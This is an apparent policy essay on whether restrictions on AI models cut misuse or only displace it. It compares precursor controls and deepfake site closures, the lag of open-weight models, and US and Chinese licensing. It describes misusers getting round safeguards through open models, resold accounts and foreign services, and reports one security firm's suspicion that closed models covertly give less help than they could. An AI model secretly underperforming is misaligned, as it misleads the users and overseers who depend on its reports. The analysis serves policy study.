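The effort that deters a shoplifter from going elsewhere is much smaller online. Someone refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds and type the same request, without travelling or learning anything new. Setting up an open-weight model without safeguards takes more effort, which may stop a casual user for a while. Diffusion could occur among hosted services if people assume that every company watches for the same abuse, but not with models that users run themselves. The local crime figures are therefore better evidence about opportunists with no convenient alternative than about AI misusers in general.

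### Drug makers

In the 1990s many producers made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in medicines. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the chemicals used to make the drug. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that the price of methamphetamine afterwards tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially.

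The price returned to its earlier level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer but approached their earlier levels within eighteen months. If the drop in admissions had faded at a steady rate over that time, the operation would have prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four or five months. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than the first few months suggested.

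The operation had a large effect because a few firms provided so much of the supply. *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who give this explanation and expect the success to be difficult to repeat for cocaine and heroin, whose sources are less centralised. The decision model holds the value of success constant, so it leaves out one cause of the quick recovery. A shortage raises the price, so anyone who can still supply the drug earns more, and the control therefore increased the reward for finding substitutes. According to *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control*, an account of the DEA's work in the 1990s, producers switched to other chemicals and diverted shipments from domestic and foreign distributors.

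A wider set of cases gives mixed results. Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, most of them in the United States and most aimed at methamphetamine. Fourteen worked, with effects that lasted from a few months to seven years. The 23 that failed targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, focused on small operations, or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes.

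Their counts also suggest that a control's place in the supply chain matters. Both closures of rogue companies worked, as did five of the ten rules on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 rules on retail sales did. This is weak evidence at most, because the numbers are small and the interventions differ in many other ways. It is consistent with the 1995 case, in which a few wholesalers supplied many producers.

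Retail controls put small producers out of business. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a law that made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription. The law reduced the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on the price of methamphetamine and concluded that production may have moved out of state. According to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the Czech Republic after the government restricted precursors, where small producers had previously dominated. The restrictions did not clearly reduce non-fatal poisonings.

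The same thing happened on a larger scale in the United States. Domestic methamphetamine production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, but Mexico became the main supplier, according to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. Between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Purity has since stayed high and the price low. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, reports average purity of 91% among street dealers and 95% among high-level suppliers, and a retail price of about $46 a gram. These figures show that the drug did not become scarce when domestic production fell by more than half, but they don't prove that US controls caused the change, because Mexican producers might have expanded anyway.

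Harsher punishment didn't hold back purer methamphetamine either. Under US federal sentencing guidelines, a dealer in highly pure methamphetamine gets the same sentence as someone with ten times the weight of an ordinary mixture. Caulkins points out that this should have pushed the market towards weaker drugs, but evidently it hasn't.

Drug makers need fresh chemicals for every batch, so a control on those chemicals hinders them each time they produce. Someone who has downloaded an AI model can use it indefinitely and pass on perfect copies for almost no money, so a shortage of the model can't last once the weights are out. Control looks more promising before then, because few companies can build a frontier model and they depend on specialised chips, which makes their supply chain somewhat like the precursor market of 1995. But the chemicals that replaced the lost supply in 1995 only had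 to make the same drug, whereas the open model that a blocked user finds two years later may be better than the one that was closed to them.

### What to expect from controls on AI

A control that makes misuse harder will probably prevent some of it outright. Complete displacement was rare in the crime studies, and hijacking fell so far that probably no more than a minority of the people deterred, most of whom were not terrorists, turned to other attacks. Using the 26% figure from Guerette and Bowers to forecast AI misuse would be a mistake, though, because it comes mainly from crimes tied to a place, committed by people who found it inconvenient to move.

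The misuse that remains after a security measure is likely to come from more capable people. Large methamphetamine producers replaced small ones, and terrorists had alternatives that ordinary hijackers lacked. This shift hardly matters for frequent, moderate harms such as petty fraud, because fewer offenders still means less harm. For rare and catastrophic harms, it can matter more than the fall in the number of offenders. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If a control stops 60 of them at random, that chance falls to 33%. But if those 60 had no chance of success and the other 40 had a 2.5% chance each, the risk is about 64% both before and after the control.

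Early results will make a control look more effective than it turns out to be, as they did after the 1995 closures. A control on AI could work for less time than those closures did, because a substitute spreads as soon as someone publishes it, or for longer, if nobody else can build a comparable model for several years.

An AI company that counts blocked requests, like an airport that counts confiscated guns, does not learn what attackers do elsewhere. Landes's data on hijackings could not have included the kidnappings and assassinations that Enders and Sandler found, because those happened outside airports. Measuring whether a safeguard reduced harm requires counting attacks carried out with any AI model or without one.

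## Where AI misuse moves when a model is closed off, and how soon

When an AI company blocks a misuser, that person can try an open-weight model, a weaker commercial model, someone else's account, a service in another country, or a method that needs no AI. These alternatives restore different amounts of the lost ability and improve at different speeds, which determines how long the restriction remains effective.

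### The alternatives

Open-weight models present the fewest obstacles to misuse. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran two leading Chinese open-weight models through cyberattack exercises and found that safeguards barely hindered the attacks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The models were also cheaper to run. One run of a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a lesser Anthropic model released seven months earlier. In the decision model, using DeepSeek's model therefore lowers both the cost of an attack and its chance of success.

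Downloading the best open models is easier than running them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's listed setup for it needs 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small group that wants the strongest open model may therefore have to rent it from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse if it chooses to.

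Weaker commercial models are good enough for simple work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the automated attacks that prompted the NCSC's guidance of 24 November 2026 relied on easily exploited weaknesses, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. A frontier model's extra skill probably adds little to such attacks, so losing access to one would not hinder the criminals behind them much.

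Someone who buys resold access gets the restricted model, so their chance of success stays the same, but they may pay more and may lose the account once the company notices. In the decision model, this buyer counts as having persisted, even if the company's records show a banned customer who never came back.

Companies in other countries may work under looser rules. Tom's Hardware reported that in August 2026, seven of the ten most heavily used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were open models built in China. A British or American licensing rule would not directly bind their makers. However, the OpenRouter figures cover developers in general, so they are weak evidence of which models attackers use.

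Older methods also still work. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, and most successful attacks still exploited known flaws, weak passwords or people's trust, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote-access service. Criminals used all four long before chatbots existed. AI can speed up each of them, so these figures don't show how many attackers did without it, but they suggest that a blocked attacker can usually turn to another method.

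### What threat reports can show

The NCSC has described attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Such attacks had risen markedly since September 2026, and Folha de Pernambuco reported that some had taken services offline or breached systems. This looks like displacement, but safeguards on closed models may not be what drove these attackers to the alternatives.

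At least part of the rise has a simpler explanation. The increase coincided with the arrival of free tools that automate penetration testing, the authorised probing of a network for weaknesses, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. An attacker who connects such a tool to a cheap open model may never have tried a closed one. To show that safeguards pushed attackers from closed models to open ones, an investigator would need to know what the same people used before, or would have used without the safeguards.

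The trade in resold access is better evidence that controls affect attackers, because buyers go to an illegal seller for something ordinary customers get directly. But some buyers may want anonymity or a lower price, and would buy from a reseller regardless of the company's safeguards.

Counts of attack tools need similar care. The security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 machines. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors internet threats, counted more than 4,200 servers on 23 November, up from under 3,700 the day before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*. Infrawatch's machine count is about twice Shadowserver's server count, and both include tools that security teams run to test their own systems.

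AI companies' reports on misuse are limited in a different way, because a company's records cannot show whether a banned user gave up or moved to an open model. A rise in bans could likewise mean more misuse or better detection. The reports are still valuable evidence about methods and skill, since they describe what a company's own customers tried. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, draws on Anthropic's reporting to argue that a full attack used to demand skills most attackers lacked, and that this barrier is weakening.

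Threat reports therefore show that attackers use the alternatives, but not what share of blocked attackers moved to them. Estimating that share requires a sudden change in access and a record of what happened elsewhere afterwards.

### What happened after three closures

The most careful study of such a change, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), is about sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated explicit images of real people. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime and required platforms to remove them on request. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for making and sharing them, shut down after a service provider withdrew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and followed three other sites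 for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

They used a synthetic control. For each site, they found a weighted mix of other pornography sections whose activity had tracked the deepfake section's before the shock, and used the mix's later activity to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the shock. They compared this estimate with the actual numbers of new posts, new contributors and new requests, where each site's data allowed.

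Deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and the increases lasted. They began after the shock on 4chan and one unnamed site, but before it on the other unnamed site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law moved the activity without suppressing it.

The finding is strong evidence that losing a major hub did not discourage people on the remaining sites. It is weaker evidence about total posting, because the researchers measured the sites that survived, and any posting that ended with MrDeepfakes has to be subtracted from the increases. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes by 1,880 contributors. That is a lot to subtract, although the deepfake section of one surviving site had more than twice as many posts and six times as many contributors. Better image generators might also have increased deepfake posting even if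 MrDeepfakes had stayed open, and the early rise on one site fits that explanation. The study was also a weak test of whether the threat of punishment deters people, because the researchers found no evidence that the sites were taking material down.

A second case comes from Civitai, a website where people share image-generation models and small add-ons that adapt them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that after Civitai banned deepfakes of real people in 2025, about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing platform. Hugging Face's rules also prohibit sexual material of this kind, so the people who moved the files were relying on weak enforcement. The figure counts files, not the images made with them, and there is no comparison group. But it illustrates how easily people can move a model once they have a copy.

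The newest case is too recent to judge. On 26 November 2026 the security company ThreatBook withdrew the free version of CyberStrikeAI, an automated penetration-testing tool, because attackers were using it. Verified businesses can still get a closed version. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CyberStrikeAI accounted for 6%, or roughly 250, of the servers that Shadowserver had identified, while a rival tool accounted for 87%. Anyone who lost CyberStrikeAI therefore had an obvious replacement. ThreatBook also warned of copies appearing elsewhere.

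In all three cases people lost a website or a tool, whereas a frontier developer's safeguards block access to a model that people cannot copy. Someone who shared images on MrDeepfakes still had the software and needed only a new audience. Someone Anthropic blocks has to find another model with similar abilities, and whether one exists depends on how far other models are behind the frontier.

### How far open models trail the frontier

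In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding, for each major open model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, matched a closed model that was then 64 days old. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Several earlier open flagship models were between two and six months behind at release, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December.

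Open models seem to trail by more in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI later put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; reported in October by Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch and AISI used different tests, so it isn't clear whether the gap stopped narrowing.

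These estimates are shorter than the wait in Commey's model, described earlier, which assumes that sophisticated adversaries take just over a year on average to get an adequate substitute. If the average wait were six months (a rate of 2 a year instead of 0.95), withholding a model would deny those adversaries about 14% of its capability after one year, compared with 39% under Commey's assumption. The real figure may lie between the two, since attackers need time to turn a newly published model into a working substitute.

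A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its lag estimate does not predict when open models will repeat them. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that progress in open models had already made the dispute over restricting Anthropic's model irrelevant. A month later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks. So the restriction still kept some cyber capability from outsiders in July, though Uren may have been only a few months early.

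### How falling costs spread a capability

The lag depends on when some developer publishes a comparable model. If none did, a capability would still spread as training became cheaper, but much more slowly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. Under the access effect, more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move further ahead while others reach their earlier level.

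Their historical examples imply that training costs fell by a factor of three to four each year. Training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and in 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. Chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better image-classification algorithms halved the computing required every nine months. Together, these improvements cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

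If a capability costs C₀ to reproduce today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, a group with a budget of C₁ can afford it after t years:

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r)

For a capability that costs $100 million today, the waiting times are:

| Group's budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
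| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years |

If training costs fall by two-thirds each year, the performance effect means that a company that still spends $100 million after the same 6.3 years gets a model that would have cost $100 billion to train at the start.

These waiting times apply only to groups that train their own models. Pilz and colleagues also assume that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and they note that publishing a model's parameters spreads its abilities at once. Such publication explains why the observed lag is a few months when the table gives a wait of several years. Training costs fall by only about 30% in four months at the threefold rate, and by just over half at the tenfold rate, so a developer that publishes a model four months behind the frontier must also spend heavily or save money in another way, such as distillation.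 Small groups get the capability when a rich developer publishes the model, years before they could afford to train one themselves.

After that they pay only to run it, and those costs have also fallen quickly. Running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) three years ago and costs $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

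The performance effect may help defenders, because leading companies can use their better models to find and stop attacks that rely on older ones. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work better in some fields than in others. A superior model might detect intrusions by a weaker one, but even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a less capable one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which extra spending no longer makes a model more useful, though they could still run far more copies than an attacker could.

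### Lasting restriction or time to prepare

Some researchers argue that governments should keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading because a single attack could be catastrophic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states can deter each other's most threatening AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, but that terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so governments have to limit what these groups can do. Under their strategy, governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect model weights from theft, and safeguards would detect and refuse malicious use.

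Hendrycks and colleagues base their approach on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States restrict enriched uranium and chemical precursors because a weapon is impossible without them, and Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes rare. They think restricting chips can work the same way for AI, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make and computing power largely determines what a model can do.

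In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. She disagrees about how long a restriction can last. She distinguishes frontier targets, the most advanced systems at a given time, from fixed-capability targets, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so a government can watch the few companies able to reach it. But preventing terrorism means containing fixed capabilities, which get cheaper every year.

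Toner uses uranium to explain the difference. If the amount needed for a bomb kept falling, governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology didn't develop like that, but Toner thinks AI is doing so.

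Toner therefore treats the gap between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when society knows what is coming and can prepare. For cyberattacks, operators of critical infrastructure could improve their security and developers could build the best models into defensive software. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to scale up vaccine production quickly. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, along with tests that predict dangerous capabilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) similarly takes the spread of a capability as given and proposes measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage.

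Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive together and the buffer could be too short for any of them. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or critical infrastructure might prove extremely hard to fix. Her argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, or measures aimed at the frontier itself, such as export controls meant to reduce the number of countries that can train the largest models. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

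If every developer able to train a near-frontier model withheld it, a group with $1 million would have to wait about four years at the threefold rate. That is long enough to build substantial protection, and it is roughly the delay Hendrycks and colleagues could hope to achieve. If one such developer publishes its model, the wait drops to months. Several currently do, most of them in China, so lasting restriction would require an agreement among rival powers as well as controls at home. Toner is right that even a perfect agreement would eventually stop working, but whether the delay is four years or four months also matters a great deal for her strategy.

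A buffer also helps only to the extent that defenders use it. According to UA.News, the attacks the NCSC described in November exploited weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years, so a few more months would not have helped organisations that were doing nothing. Others are using the time, including the UK government, which found hundreds of potential flaws in its own code in a pilot of frontier AI, as techUK reported. For biological weapons the buffer may need to be much longer, because defenders need factories and stockpiles that take years to build, while a software update takes days.

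### Ordinary users and attackers

Restrictions may also push AI use to places where authorities see less of it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that when governments or companies restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to unapproved tools, providers outside Western regulation or models on their own computers. Gomes favours keeping open models available while building checks into the hardware that runs them.

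His evidence for this displacement is indirect. Part of it concerns chip smuggling, which is a response to export controls, not model safeguards. He also points out that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that simple software now lets people run them at home. But people also choose open models for their price, privacy and adaptability, so the market's overall growth can't be attributed to restrictions.

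The most direct figure comes from a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that a workplace ban does not end use. However, the survey covers employees trying to get their work done, and it does not show whether they would have stopped if their employers had offered an approved tool. That comparison is necessary to support Gomes's argument.

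Legitimate security firms resemble a blocked attacker more closely, because they ask models for the same kind of help. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain that their security company, Hacktron, tests open models partly because Fable blocks security work and partly because they suspect other closed models of covertly giving less help than they could. They ran eight models on the code of a web application whose developers had already fixed 15 known flaws, and found that open models narrowly trailed the best closed ones. This is one vendor's account, but it shows that restrictions give skilled, honest users a reason to look for substitutes.

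An employee or a security firm would probably come back for an approved, monitored service if it worked well, but a criminal wants to avoid the monitoring. Gomes concedes that people who deliberately evade oversight would still go elsewhere. Supervised access is therefore likely to ease the burden of restrictions on legitimate users much more than it reduces the attacks that move elsewhere.

His point about visibility applies to attackers more than his evidence does. While someone misusing a model stays on a company's service, the company can record their requests, warn a victim and help the police. After a refusal, that person may continue on a private computer where nobody is watching. For common and moderate harms, this strengthens the case for the logging and investigation that Anderljung and Hazell suggest for spear phishing. Helping someone with a biological weapon in order to keep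 watching them would be far too dangerous, so it is better to refuse even if the company loses sight of them.

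## Licences to develop or release a model

If one company refuses a misuser's request, the misuser can try another company's model. A licensing law could make that harder within a country by requiring every developer to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model. The law would also let officials decide which models people can use.

In a full licensing regime, a threshold determines which developers need a licence. A developer above the threshold applies to a licensing authority, describing its model and safeguards, and the authority tests the model. The authority can attach conditions to its approval, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. It then monitors the developer, and can withdraw the licence if the developer breaks the conditions or the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

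Some AI companies asked for licensing in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Congress that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability, and Anthropic endorsed a similar idea in comments to a US agency, according to Mises Wire, which is critical of such rules. US policy has since moved away from licensing, and Executive Order 14409 contains a clause against making it mandatory.

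### An American bill and a Chinese filing system

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would have the Department of Energy test the largest AI models, and only another act of Congress could change the size above which models are tested.

China already has a working licensing system under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out the tests.

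| Step | American bill | Chinese system |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Application | None, but developers must take part and hand over code, data or weights on request | Filing, with documents on the company's own tests |
| Tests | Simulated attacks, including jailbreaks, with no pass mark | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks; at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of them |
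| Conditions | None on a model's safeguards | Filter training data, watch for illegal requests, report illegal use |
| Monitoring | No regular checks after release, though the department can keep requesting information | Inspections, and a new internal assessment after major updates |
| Withdrawal | Release is unlawful while a developer fails to cooperate; fines of at least $1 million a day | Officials can order a provider to suspend the service |

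Because the American bill has no pass mark, a developer could release a model that did badly in every test, as long as the developer took part and handed over what the department asked for. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't clearly make a developer wait for the results, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes them as required before a model reaches the market.

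The bill could still lead to a true licence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme certain to become an active one, though the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced and had not moved since, as of June 2026. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office reuses the section headings of S. 2938.

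Scholars disagree about whether China's filing amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, writes that regulators do not accept a filing until they are satisfied with the model. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and found two parallel procedures. An older filing for algorithms is largely a formality. For public chatbots and image generators, a company must also give officials test accounts before launch, and may have to retrain the model several times before officials accept it.

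That supports Sheehan's reading for public-facing models. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The authorities publish only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or why. The process can also become stricter or looser without a change in the law. Beijing had cut its average filing time to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe the country's policy as cycling between control and growth, depending on how China views its technological and economic position.

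The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. The same notice reports that another 955 applications, which use an already filed model, had completed a separate local registration. In December 2023, 64 services had completed the filing, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). These figures count services, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

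### What a licence does to misusers

A licensing law affects criminals only through what lawful developers release, because criminals do not apply for licences. It helps mainly by making safeguards common. In the earlier example of two companies, attackers all moved to the one without checks once they knew which it was. If the law requires checks at both, attackers have no reason to move. The American bill also treats publishing an open-weight model as deployment, so a version with a pass mark could stop a dangerous model before anyone downloads it.

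Licence conditions can also require security against theft, since a thief who copies a model's weights can remove the safeguards. Neither system requires much security of this kind. Under the Chinese standard, providers train and run models on separate computers, partly to prevent leaks. The American bill has no security requirements for developers, and it lets the department request model weights. If officials requested the weights of every frontier model, one agency would hold copies of the country's most capable systems. The bill limits requests to what the programme needs, but it has no rules on how the department must protect the copies.

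Traceability raises the punishment a misuser can expect. Chinese providers must keep records of their users' illegal activity and report it to the authorities, and the standard calls for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited requests. Since prohibited content includes incitement to subvert state power, these records can lead officials to political critics as easily as to fraudsters.

Whether the required safeguards reduce serious misuse depends on what the authority tests. None of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard specifically covers help with cyberattacks or weapons, although the list includes the promotion of terrorism and a catch-all for other illegal content. A 90% pass rate would also do little to stop a persistent person. If a model refused nine in ten dangerous requests at random, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. The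 American bill's tests are better suited to serious misuse because they would cover weaponisation by terrorists and foreign adversaries and use testers about as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

Chinese police found similar gaps when they inspected filed and registered services in 2026. Most operators had concentrated on stopping their models from saying the wrong thing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Some models' interfaces had such loose identity checks and usage limits that criminals might use the interfaces to support cybercrime. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with their training data. The police described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety.

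A licensing authority also can't control developers outside its jurisdiction. Chinese companies have released several open models with around a trillion parameters, according to UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). The best Chinese open model is closer to the frontier than the best American one, so if American open models were refused licences, attackers could still use a better model than any that had been blocked. China's rules let officials block foreign services that don't comply, but blocking a service doesn't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

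Some developers within regulators' reach ignore the rules. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, Chinese regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is about six times the number of filed and registered services, though some of the non-compliant products may have been filed.

Other models escape licensing because they fall below the threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but OpenAI almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models like this gain much of their ability from extra computation while they answer a question, which a threshold on training computation doesn't count.

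Better algorithms widen the gap. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today, and the requirement halves every nine months, the rate seen for image classifiers. After eighteen months, a developer could train a model with the same ability using 10^26 operations, without crossing the threshold.

### Compliance costs and new entrants

Every licensed developer has to pay for lawyers, testers and record-keeping, and some of these costs are the same whatever the company's size. Suppose the fixed costs come to $10 million a year. A company with $50 million in revenue spends 20% of it on them, while one with $5 billion spends 0.2%. If each would otherwise keep 15% of its revenue as profit, the small company goes from a profit of $7.5 million to a loss of $2.5 million, and the large company's profit falls from $750 million to $740 million. A company with profit margin m stays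 profitable after paying a fixed cost F only if its revenue exceeds F/m, which here is about $67 million.

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers some evidence on whether rules like this help large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside vendors that supplied services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these vendors for EU users fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17%, according to the working-paper version, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020). Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that used personal data.

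The websites dropped small vendors without any regulator telling them to. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors have more resources for compliance, and that websites may prefer them because their products are better. Hospitals and banks could likewise favour large AI suppliers if using an unapproved or poorly documented model exposed them to legal risk. But the effect may not last. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* stresses that the harm to competition was short-term. The GDPR also affected thousands of vendors of every size, so it is a better guide to China's broad filing system than to a licence for a few frontier developers.

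In China the number of filed services has grown almost twentyfold in under three years, so filing has not prevented entry. However, Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reports that 109 of 201 models registered in Beijing were adapted from models already on the register. Many newcomers therefore depend on a developer whose model is already registered. High training costs would encourage this dependence anyway, but those developers can raise their prices or withdraw access.

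The fixed cost of a licence matters much less if only frontier developers need one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the US has five to ten frontier developers and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that can spend $500 million on a model can afford another $10 million. Delay might hurt it more, since a two-month wait for approval would use up most of a three-month lead over foreign competitors.

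A high threshold exempts small companies at first, but a fixed number of operations becomes cheaper to reach over time. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and chips double their performance per dollar every two years, the same run will cost $25 million in four years. The threshold would then cover companies it was not meant to include, while better algorithms would let models with dangerous abilities fall below it. In 2024, California's legislature considered a bill that used the 10^26 threshold but covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to train.

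Common rules can even help a newcomer. Without them, companies get access to government testers and influence over who may use a model through private arrangements, such as Anthropic's coordination with the US government over Mythos. A law with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would give a newcomer the same treatment as an established company. The American bill has neither a deadline nor an appeal, and Chinese officials don't publish refusals, so neither system offers much of this protection.

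### Regulatory capture

A licensing authority's decisions are worth a great deal to the companies it regulates, which gives them a reason to influence it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise.

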